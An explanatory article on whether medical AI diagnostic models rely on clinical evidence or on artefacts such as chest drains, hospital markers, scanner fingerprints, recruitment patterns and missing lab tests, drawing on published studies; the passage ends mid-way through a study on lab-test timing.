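# Do AI diagnostic systems rely on clinical evidence or on artefacts in their inputs?

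## What separates clinical evidence from an artefact?

An AI diagnostic system is a computer program that takes in information about a patient, such as an X-ray, a heart tracing or a health record, and estimates whether the patient has a given disease. Most are built with machine learning, in which an algorithm searches thousands of past cases with known diagnoses for patterns that go along with the diagnosis. The resulting model is based on these patterns rather than on rules written by people. The method works well, and in some tasks it matches specialists. But hospital data also contain many patterns that have little to do with biology. A hospital may stamp its own marker on every X-ray, and the tubes and wires placed in seriously ill patients show up in later images.

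An artefact is a feature of the input that comes from how staff collected the data or handled the patient, not from the disease. A model that relies on an artefact can get the right answer as long as the artefact and the disease occur together, but it fails when they don't. How often real systems do this, and how to detect it, depends partly on experiments and partly on definitions, which are less settled than they seem.

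### How developers train a model and test it

Developers begin with labelled cases, each pairing an input (say, a chest X-ray) with the answer (collapsed lung or no collapsed lung). The model is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. To train it, developers repeatedly run the cases through the formula, compare the outputs with the labels, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. A formula that flexible could memorise its cases, so developers keep some back. Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, describes the usual division into a training set to fit the model, a validation set to choose between versions during development, and a test set to measure the final model's performance. The validation and test cases are called "held out" because the model never trains on them.

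Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Both depend on a threshold, because most models return a score instead of a yes or no. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also causes more false alarms. The AUC does not depend on a single threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Below 0.5, the model ranks patients without the disease above patients with it more often than the reverse.

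Developers usually get held-out cases by splitting one collection at random. A model that has only memorised its training cases will do badly on these new ones, but a model that relies on artefacts can still do well, because any marks the hospital stamped on the training images are on the test images too.

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when position no longer indicated the shape, it did no better than random guessing. At least three rules fitted the training pictures (shape, position and number of white pixels), and no amount of testing on pictures with the same layout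 can distinguish them.

Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, similarly planted an artefact in medical images. They added a small tag to a growing share of the images that showed a lung mass and trained networks on the resulting data. They then tested the networks on held-out images with the same arrangement and on images where only the healthy patients carried the tag. On chest X-rays, the more closely the tag followed the diagnosis in training, the higher the AUC on the first test and the lower the AUC on the reversed one, so the artefact improved the ordinary test result while making the model worse. On CT scans, the AUC on the reversed test fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for a network pretrained on everyday photographs.

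### A detector of chest drains

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors usually treat this with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up on any X-ray taken afterwards. Suppose a hospital has the following 1,000 chest X-rays.

| | Drain visible | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 160 | 40 | 200 |
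| No pneumothorax | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A model that detects only drains would flag 160 of the 200 patients with a pneumothorax, a sensitivity of 80%, and leave 760 of the 800 without one unflagged, a specificity of 95%. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with a pneumothorax above a random patient without one, counting ties as half. The probability that only the patient with a pneumothorax has a drain, so that the model ranks the pair correctly, is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The model ties when both patients have drains (probability 0.04) or neither does (0.19), which adds 0.115 and brings the AUC to 0.875. This is a respectable figure, and a random held-out sample would give a similar AUC because it would have the same make-up.

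Suppose a hospital then uses the model in its emergency department to read the films of patients who have just arrived with chest pain. None of them has been treated yet, so none has a drain, and the model flags no one. Its sensitivity is zero, its specificity is 100% and its AUC is 0.5. These are also the patients who most need the diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill while a treated one is usually benign. The example is exaggerated, but *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in a real model, which had an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

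The model learned to rely on the drain even though training worked correctly. Of the 200 images with a drain, 160 (80%) show a pneumothorax; of the 800 without, 40 (5%) do. A model that outputs 80% for the first group and 5% for the second is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, and training rewards this. Kina and Petersen (2026) argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that shortcuts in general should be understood this way, because training by default fits each group to its own disease rate in the training data. In the emergency department, where no patient has a drain, the model then gives every patient 5%, whatever the true rate among them.

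Newer models have the same problem. Foundation models are large networks, trained on broad collections of data, that others can adapt to particular tasks. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compared several on small pneumothoraces, training only a simple classifier on top of each unchanged network. Most did well when a chest tube was present, but none did better than guessing when there was no tube.

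### A correlation in the data and a model that relies on it

The table of drains describes a spurious correlation, a link between a cue and the label that exists in the data whether or not anyone trains a model. A cue is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data, the model relies on it, and it stops predicting the label when conditions change. People tend to skip the second requirement. A model relies on a cue if its output changes when the cue changes and all else stays fixed, so the direct check would be to erase the drain from an image, leave the lung as it is, and see whether the score changes.

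Encoding is a weaker property than reliance. A feature is encoded if one can read it out of the model's internal representation, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, are firm that encoding does not show reliance. A network may well encode which hospital an image came from without that information affecting the diagnosis.

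These distinctions earn their keep, because similar correlations can produce quite different models. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays for detection of missed pneumothorax* (2020) compared several pneumothorax models on images without chest tubes. The AUC of the rival models fell by 5.3% to 8.8%, while the new model held roughly steady. A sharper contrast comes from Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. Their network detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. They then put together a test set in which patients with and without fractures had similar profiles on patient traits and hospital variables, from age to the scanner, and the AUC fell to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from chance. When they put another team's hip fracture model through the same kind of matching,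 it scored 0.99 before and 0.99 after. (They had fewer variables to match on in that case, so the clean result is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks.)

Kina and Petersen's experiment distinguishes what a network encodes from what it relies on. They trained a network on chest X-rays in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases and 25% of the other cases had a drain. When every sick patient in the test had a drain and no healthy one did, the AUC was 0.995. When the link was reversed, it fell to 0.226, which shows that the network relied heavily on the drain. But when they rescaled the network's final scores separately for images with and without a drain, the AUC was 0.73 in both tests. Rescaling cannot add information about the lungs, so the network must have encoded signs of the disease all along, but the drain had outweighed them in the original scores.

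A model may rely on a chest drain even when the lung is also visible. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives two common explanations for this kind of preference: training tends to settle on whichever cue is easier to learn, and on whichever is less noisy. A drain has sharp edges and looks much the same from patient to patient, whereas the edge of a slightly collapsed lung is a faint line. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in sampling. Drains go with pneumothorax in any hospital that treats it, so collecting more films of the same sort will not remove the correlation. If a marker happens to appear on most of the positive films, that correlation comes from who supplied the films.

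A confounder is a factor, such as the hospital, that is linked to both the input and the label. In Kooi's example, one of two sites uses only Siemens scanners and also serves an area with more smokers, so the look of the scan is correlated with the type of lung nodule, though neither causes the other. Much of the machine learning literature calls the artefact itself a confounder, which the survey advises against. By the stricter definition, a chest drain is not a confounder, because it is a consequence of a diagnosis that somebody has already made.

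Whatever its source, the link becomes a practical problem under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was built on. Distribution shift can also lower performance when the model uses no shortcut. Kooi imagines a model that detects every case on manufacturer A's machines and half of those on manufacturer B's. If 90% of the test cases come from A, overall sensitivity is 95%; at a hospital where 90% come from B, it is 55%. A drop in performance at a new hospital is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but it doesn't prove there is one.

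Researchers often call reliance on an unintended cue a Clever Hans effect, after a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. The horse got 89% of answers right when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not.

### Four kinds of cue

Most of what a model can pick up falls somewhere between clinical evidence and artefact, the labels used so far for the lung and the drain. Cues can be sorted into four kinds. Signs of the disease are its direct effects on the body, such as the visible edge of a collapsed lung. Patient characteristics, such as age or a recent fall, change how likely the disease was before anyone looked at the image (the prior probability). Care-process signals are traces of what clinicians did, such as a drain or an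 order marked urgent. Acquisition artefacts come from the equipment and its handling, such as a scanner's noise pattern or a tag in the corner of the image.

Other schemes group these inputs differently. Badgeley and colleagues put the scanner model and the urgency of the order into one class, "hospital process". The two are worth separating because urgency reflects someone's judgement about the patient, which the scanner model usually does not. Juodelyte and colleagues distinguish patient-level from environment-level confounders and classify both hospital devices and image tags as "external".

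Almost everyone would accept a diagnosis based on the edge of the lung and reject one based on scanner noise. People still disagree about patient characteristics and care-process signals because both carry real information. For patient characteristics, one example is *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction*, which used registry data on 3.5 million Swedes aged 50 and over to predict who would break a hip within a year. It reached an AUC of 0.89 without anyone examining a patient. A doctor who ignored a patient's age would judge fracture risk less accurately.

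The objection is to such information entering through the image without anyone knowing. If the model's score already reflects the patient's age, a radiologist who also adjusts for age counts it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining an image model's output with patient data as if the two were independent, and got an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, and the combination still beat the patient data alone, which got 0.79. But a model will also apply the priors it learned at one hospital to patients at the next, even though the age at which people break hips and who gets sent for an X-ray differ between a trauma centre and a village clinic.

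Care-process signals are, if anything, more informative. In Badgeley and colleagues' data, hospital process variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the X-ray itself. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) used records of 42.9 million hospital admissions that contained demographic details and first-day charges but no measurements of the patient's body. They predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, while a published benchmark with full clinical records had reached 0.95. The charges are predictive because they reflect what clinicians suspected, including through the tests they ordered, so, as the researchers point out, such a model relies on the clinicians' own judgement.

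Whether that is a fault depends on the model's task. Prognosis, predicting how a patient will fare, already assumes a course of treatment, so a prognostic model can arguably use what clinicians have done so far. A hospital counting last year's pneumothorax cases from its archive can also use drains. But a model that diagnoses patients when they arrive has to work before clinicians have acted. A drain that raises the probability of pneumothorax from 20% to 80% in the archive doesn't help there, and its absence does harm, because the model treats an untreated patient as probably healthy. The survey illustrates the general point with photographs of birds, where whether the background is a spurious cue depends on whether the task is to identify the species or the habitat.

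The four kinds also overlap. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax models perform differently for men and women, which looks like an effect of a patient characteristic. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that drains were unevenly distributed between the sexes in two large datasets. In one of them, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant after the researchers balanced the images for drains, so most of it had apparently been a care-process signal. Acquisition artefacts can also carry clinical information. Phuntsho and colleagues point out that the scanner or hospital can correlate with disease severity and how patients were referred, so a developer who removes every trace of the scanner may remove a shortcut, legitimate information, or both.

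## What artefacts have systems that read images and recordings relied on?

Researchers have found diagnostic models relying on chest drains and on artefacts from other sources, including the hospital that supplied the data, the way staff handled the patient or the film, the machine, and the way a study recruited its participants. The evidence varies in strength. Some researchers changed a cue, or its link to the disease, and measured the effect on the model, while others showed little more than that the cue was available.

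### The hospital that took the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The gap was partly due to the patients, since most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. It was also partly due to the labelling software, which at Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

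A network trained on films from the NIH and Mount Sinai together had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the same two places, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. AUC is the proportion of pairs, each made up of a film with pneumonia and a film without it, in which the network gives the pneumonia film the higher score. When the two collections are pooled, many pairs contain one film from each hospital. A network that recognises the hospital can rank most of those pairs correctly, because Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia films but only 20% of the rest. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without considering the lungs at all, gives an AUC of 0.861.

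The hospital was therefore a powerful cue for pneumonia. To test whether networks used it, the team assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, with half from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new films from these two hospitals | AUC on films from Indiana |
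|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Every network trained with pneumonia cases split unequally between hospitals did better than the balanced network on films from those hospitals and worse on films from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the experiment never altered the features that identify the hospital in an individual film. But it changed little besides the link between hospital and disease, so the results are hard to explain unless the networks relied on which hospital a film came from.

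Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side (a laterality marker), and its style differs between hospitals. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital a film came from relied heavily on these tokens, but could also identify it without them. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, the network could identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average.

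Using data from only one hospital does not avoid the problem. Another network sorted 6,254 portable films from Mount Sinai into inpatient and emergency department without error. When the team looked through the images afterwards, they found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could have used the department to predict pneumonia, as it had used the hospital.

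In 2020, many developers of COVID-19 detectors created a more extreme version of this problem by taking their positive films from one collection and their negative films from another, so the source perfectly predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive films, largely figures from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative films from the NIH. Their networks did very well on held-out films but lost half of that performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish films, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also scored high on films from their own dataset and low on films from outside it. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when the team counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had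 noted signs of the disease, so mismatched labels were probably not the cause.

Unlike the other studies, this one went on to edit the films. The researchers swapped only the laterality markers between a positive and a negative film. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative film and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which almost never changed the output as much. Shoulders tended to sit higher in the positive films, and when the researchers moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the image, the odds rose about 700-fold. These results show reliance in the strict sense, although the figures describe individual films rather than an average over many.

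The networks also relied partly on the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues trained image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive, and these networks made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does, as well as altering the markers and image borders. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from signs of the disease. Half of the performance carried over to new hospitals, but they estimated that the disease accounted for less than that, because other cues, such as the patient's position, also work there.

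### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained and mounted on slides, and AI systems read digital scans of those slides. Laboratories cut, stain and scan in slightly different ways, so a scan can contain traces of the hospital it came from. Many newer systems start from a pathology foundation model, which converts each small patch of a scan into a list of numbers, and developers train a classifier on those numbers. If the numbers encode the hospital, every product built on that model can inherit the artefact.

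*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten public models and found a signature of the medical centre in all of them. The models' representations predicted the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer. This shows that the models encode the centre, but the evidence that classifiers rely on it came from their mistakes. When a classifier got the cancer type wrong, the error tended to trace back to patches of other cancer types from the same centre.

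A larger comparison followed in June 2026. Researchers from BIFOLD, a Berlin institute for machine learning, worked with the company Aignostics and others to build PathoROB, a public benchmark of around 100,000 image patches from 34 medical centres. They tested 20 foundation models on it and could identify the hospital a patch came from with 88% to 98% accuracy using the models' representations. In one case, a classifier confidently called a clearly malignant patch normal because it had learned to associate slides from that hospital with healthy tissue.

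The benchmark also gives each model a robustness index, which measures how far shared biology outweighs a shared medical centre in determining which patches lie close together in the model's representation (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). The 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and none was fully robust, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which cites an earlier version of the results. A low index means that classifiers built on the model are at risk of relying on the medical centre. It does not show that any particular classifier does, because that also depends on how strongly medical centre and diagnosis are correlated in the classifier's training data.

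Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692), and models that had learned from text reports as well as images were among the best. But *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (July 2026) still treats the effect of the hospital as a defect of current models and describes how it could cause harm. If one institution contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones, the stain or the scanner predicts the diagnosis. Developers have begun to report PathoROB scores alongside accuracy, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) reported higher scores for every model retrained with its method.

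### Drains, rulers and letters on the film

The chest drain is an artefact of treatment. The pneumothorax model of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did much worse on cases without a drain, and it is the standard example of what they call hidden stratification, in which a model fails in a subgroup of patients while its average performance looks good. In the table of 1,000 X-rays above, a detector of drains has an overall sensitivity of 80%, but its sensitivity is 100% in treated patients and 0% in untreated patients. Ordinary datasets record only the disease, so the figure for untreated patients stays hidden unless someone has checked which X-rays contain a drain.

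A performance gap between subgroups suggests that a model relies on an artefact, but doesn't prove it. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and small ones are harder to see, so even a model that ignored drains would probably do worse on X-rays without them. Kina and Petersen's experiment with drains and Badgeley and colleagues' matched test for hip fractures are more convincing because both changed the link between cue and disease. The 2025 comparison of foundation models suggests that newer models still rely on drains.

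Staff also leave traces on the image itself, such as the labels on bone X-rays that identify the radiographer or distinguish left from right. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* reports that Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and collaborators used 40,561 X-rays of arms, wrists and hands to train three networks to separate normal from abnormal films. One was trained on the original images, one on images with a black box over the labels, and one on the labels alone. The network trained on the labels alone reached an AUC of 0.638, so the labels carried some information about the diagnosis. A radiologist then inspected heatmaps, which highlight the regions with most influence on the output, for 500 test films. The labels were emphasised in 89% of the heatmaps for the network trained on the original images, while 91% emphasised anatomy when the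 labels were covered.

The AUCs make the 89% weaker evidence that the network relied on the labels. The network with covered labels scored 0.857, slightly more than the 0.844 of the network with visible labels. If the labels had contributed much to the second network's performance, covering them should have lowered the score, because the test films had the same labels as the training films. Probably the network emphasised the labels but they contributed little to its correct answers, or the anatomy was an equally good substitute. Heatmaps also come from an approximate method, and DeGrave and colleagues checked what theirs suggested by editing the film. Yi's team compared separately trained networks, which is a looser test than covering the label and running the same network again.

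Physics World also recounts the case of a network for malignant skin lesions that turned out to be detecting rulers, which appeared for scale in the photographs of cancerous lesions. A ruler is arguably a care-process signal more than a photographic accident. A doctor who takes the trouble to measure a lesion presumably finds it worrying already, and the network picks up that worry second-hand. On a patient's own snapshot of a mole there would be no ruler, and no doctor's suspicion either. (Physics World applies "hidden stratification" to any learning of irrelevant features. The narrower meaning, failure in a subgroup behind a good average, is the more useful one.)

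### Two machines of the same model

Scanners of the same model can leave different artefacts, so hospitals may not solve the scanner problem by buying identical equipment. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, a fairly new technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. It can map blood and oxygen without surgery or injections. The team examined four machines of one commercial model and found that each left its own fingerprint: ring-shaped noise, streaks from broken or mistimed sensors, and small differences in laser energy.

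The researchers corrected the images for these faults in several steps, which removed most of the visible traces. A network could still tell two of the machines apart perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. It reached an AUC of 0.98 from a patch three millimetres across, about 1% of the picture, as long as it had the images from all six laser wavelengths.

The main experiment used calf images of 295 people, some healthy and some with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. Bender and colleagues trained networks to detect the disease, varying the correlation between imaging machine and diagnosis in the training data from none to total. At a correlation of 0.5 (with groups of equal size, 75% of the patients and 25% of the healthy people imaged on the first machine), the network performed well on test sets with the same imbalance, but its AUC dropped sharply as the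 imbalance weakened and reversed. It tended to classify people imaged on the first machine as ill and those imaged on the second as healthy. With no correlation in training, the network performed about equally on both machines. With a total correlation, its output depended only on the machine.

The researchers controlled the link between cue and disease themselves, as in Zech and colleagues' experiment, which makes the case for reliance strong. Bias was detectable even at a correlation of 0.25, or a split of roughly 62% to 38%, and an imbalance of that size could arise by chance in a small study. Bender and colleagues suggest that the networks became biased so easily because the machine was far easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUC was only about 0.77. It might take a larger imbalance to bias a network if the disease were easier to recognise or the machine harder to recognise.

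Their networks also show that a system can encode an artefact without relying on it. Even after balanced training, the early layers carried more information about the machine than about the patient's health. The deeper layers, closer to the output, carried more about the patient's health, and the diagnosis showed no notable bias. The machine's fingerprint was present throughout, but it did harm only when the training data made it useful for diagnosis.

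The main results come from a convolutional network, an established design for images. The team repeated the experiments with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and got the same pattern. However, the two machines in the disease experiment were different versions of the same model, so some of the fingerprint may belong to the version and not the individual machine. Still, a single machine can produce a similar problem over time. Sensors degrade and engineers replace parts, so if a study images all its patients in spring and all its healthy volunteers in autumn, these changes may be enough for a network to tell the two groups apart.

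### Beer, beans and knees

In all of these cases the image contained some real sign of disease, and the argument was over how much the model used it. A group at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital system, avoided that ambiguity by choosing a target that should leave no sign in the image. They trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease, to predict whether the patient drank beer or ate refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. In a passage quoted in Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the researchers wrote that the models "are not uncovering a hidden truth", but the results were not mere chance either.

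Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be double edged sword in medical research* names race, gender, the city where the X-ray was taken and the scanner model as variables the network used to predict what patients eat and drink. The city is a confounder in the strict sense because people in different cities eat and drink differently and each city's clinic has its own equipment, which leaves traces in the X-ray. Recognising the scanner therefore helps a network identify the city and predict the patient's diet.

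A modest difference between cities can produce similar numbers. If 60% of people drink beer in one city and 40% do in another of equal size, a model that recognises only the city would predict beer drinking with an AUC of 0.60, not far below the result for beans. Matching the result for beer would require a bigger difference between cities or several cues together, such as city and gender.

The networks kept some of their ability even after the team tried to remove the influence of the manufacturer and the site. They could also predict the year in which an X-ray was taken. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, said in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that if a network is stopped from learning one such element, it will learn another that it had previously ignored.

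The evidence for reliance here is an argument by elimination, since nobody edited a film to make it look as if it came from another scanner. The knee holds no direct sign of beer drinking, so whatever lifts the AUC above 0.5 must be something else that correlates with it. A small part of the signal could still be physiological, because diet affects body weight and weight shows in a knee X-ray. The argument also doesn't show how much each variable contributed. It is still a good warning about claims of discovery. A network that appears to find a disease in an image where no doctor can see one could likewise be using city, scanner and gender, and people publish results with AUCs like 0.73. Hill concluded that the burden of proof "just goes way up" for such claims.

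### COVID-19 in a recorded sentence

During the pandemic, many groups reported that a smartphone could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough or a voice. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 such papers by July 2022, of which 44 reported performance above 0.90. Their own study, part of the British government's pandemic response, was larger than any before it, with recordings from 67,842 people who had a laboratory test result, 23,514 of them positive. Participants coughed, breathed out sharply, and read a sentence aloud.

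With an ordinary random split into training and test sets, the best classifier (also a transformer) reached an AUC of 0.846 on the spoken sentence. The team suspected that this score was due more to how volunteers were recruited than to any sound specific to the virus. Some volunteers came from the national testing service, where most people had taken a test because they felt ill. The others came from a survey that tested randomly chosen residents whether or not they had symptoms, and it contributed a larger share of uninfected people. As a result, infection and symptoms were much more strongly correlated among the volunteers (0.66) than they would be in a general population with 2% infected (0.15). A classifier could do well by detecting that someone sounded ill, or was of a certain age or gender.

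Matching, a standard tool of epidemiology, breaks this link by choosing whom to include. Coppock and colleagues grouped people who shared a gender, recruitment source and ten-year age band, and who gave the same answers on six items: cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, runny or blocked nose, and whether they had any symptom at all. Within each group they kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people. Suppose one group, women in their thirties with a cough and a sore throat, contains 60 infected and 12 uninfected people. The matched set keeps 12 of each. Knowing that a voice belongs to someone in this group then doesn't help predict whether she is infected, since the odds are even. If a classifier still does better than chance on the matched set, it must be using the infection's effect on the sound or some factor that the researchers didn't measure.

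On the matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, the AUC was 0.619. A classifier trained on matched data, so that it could not learn the shortcut, reached only 0.635. Kina and Petersen found a usable sign of disease in addition to the chest-drain shortcut, but here there was apparently little else to find. Even the remaining performance may not depend entirely on signs of the virus. In one follow-up analysis, with a simpler classifier, the researchers replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person, which should have removed any trace of the virus. The AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55 rather than to 0.50, so unmeasured factors, perhaps background noise or unreported symptoms, may account for part of the performance. The researchers call these checks inconclusive.

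COVID-19 causes coughs, so by the definitions used so far a cough is a sign of the disease and not an artefact. One can therefore object that matching on cough is unfair, because a classifier that detects a cough is using real clinical evidence. Coppock and colleagues accept the causal link, but reply that people already know whether they are coughing and can say so on a form, so a recording is useful only if it adds information to the form. They also argue that recruitment had made the link between cough and infection much stronger than it naturally is.

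The audio classifiers had mostly been detecting what participants could have told the researchers themselves. The researchers checked the practical value of their classifier in a test population with realistic proportions of people with symptoms. A simple model based on reported symptoms, age and other personal details had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for the audio classifier and 0.787 for the two combined. On another group's recordings, the symptom model scored 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the researchers' audio classifier and 0.66 for the other group's.

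## How do missing tests and the timing of care become predictors?

Health records hold even more signals about the care process than X-rays do, because almost every entry depends on somebody deciding to make it. A lactate test measures lactic acid in the blood, which rises when organs run short of oxygen. The presence of a result also shows that a clinician was worried enough to order the test. If there is no result, the clinician probably wasn't worried, and a model can learn from that too. When the absence of a value itself predicts the outcome, it is called informative missingness.

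### Why a value is missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is absent. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the standard mechanisms with examples from hospitals. Values are missing completely at random if their absence has nothing to do with the patient, as when a laboratory technician forgets to enter a result. They are missing at random, a confusing name, if their absence depends only on information in the record. For example, staff may fail to record height more often for patients of a certain weight and sex, both of which are recorded. Values are missing not at random if their absence depends on something outside the record, which may be the missing value itself. For example, a patient may have no lactate result because the clinician expected a normal one.

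If heights are missing at random, an analyst can estimate them from other patients of the same weight and sex. This doesn't work for lactate, because among patients with similar records, clinicians tested the ones who looked ill at the bedside. An estimate based on those patients will be too high for the others. An analyst can't check whether values are missing at random, because that would require the missing values. Ehrig, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, describe assumptions about why data are missing as untestable and think it implausible that all the gaps in health records are missing at random.

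"Missing" is a slightly misleading term for a test that nobody meant to do. In *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020) instead use "informative presence", and they use "informative observation" for the timing and frequency of measurements. Clinicians decide whom to test based partly on things that are never recorded, such as a patient's colour or a relative's remark.

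Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019), in *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, looked at 36 common laboratory tests in a Boston hospital's intensive care records, which covered 32,618 patients on their first day. Over the first three days, the share of patients without a given result ranged from 1% to 88%, depending on the test. Sicker patients had fewer missing tests (a correlation of −0.315 with a standard severity score on day one). Researchers who drop every patient with an incomplete record, a common practice, are therefore left with a sicker group than they started with.

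### How a model takes in the gap

Most models need a number for every input, so developers usually fill gaps in the data, a step called imputation. They can insert the average value or carry forward the patient's last result. In multiple imputation, they use a statistical model of the other data to draw several plausible values for each gap, and combine the results. A model can sometimes still detect a gap after it has been filled. If every patient without a lactate result gets the same average figure, a flexible model can learn to recognise that figure, as Digitale and colleagues note.

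A developer who wants the model to use the absence can add a missing indicator, an extra input that is 1 when the value is missing and 0 otherwise. In a simple model with one laboratory test, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁X + γR

where p is the patient's risk, X is the test result (or a filler value if there is none) and R is the missing indicator. Training sets the other three numbers. If γ is negative, the model lowers the risk of anyone who did not have the test.

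Some models can handle missing values without imputation or an indicator. A decision tree splits patients by, for example, whether their lactate is above a certain level, and many current versions send patients with no result down whichever branch gives the smaller error in training. Such a model can learn from a missing test even if its developers never considered that it might.

A model can represent timing as the number of tests, the hours since the last one or the rate of testing over a day. Sisk and colleagues describe a method that moves a result towards the average as it ages, so that older results count for less. Of the 36 articles in their review, 24 used indicators of missing data or summaries like these.

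Digitale and colleagues compared several ways of handling missing values, using records of 886 children on ventilators. They filled in the values that were actually missing to make a complete dataset, created 300 incomplete versions by deleting values under different mechanisms, and then tried to recover the deleted values. Carrying the last result forward gave the smallest errors, ahead of much more complex methods. That makes sense in intensive care, where staff measure often and repeat a test when they expect a change. The amount of missing data affected the predictions more than the mechanism did. But the team used the same mechanism for the training and test cases, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model moves to a place where staff order tests for different reasons.

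### A normal blood count at four in the morning

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well the timing of a test alone predicts survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals within one year, covering 272 types of laboratory test. For each type of test a patient had received, they picked one result at random and used it to predict whether the patient was alive three years after the end of that year.

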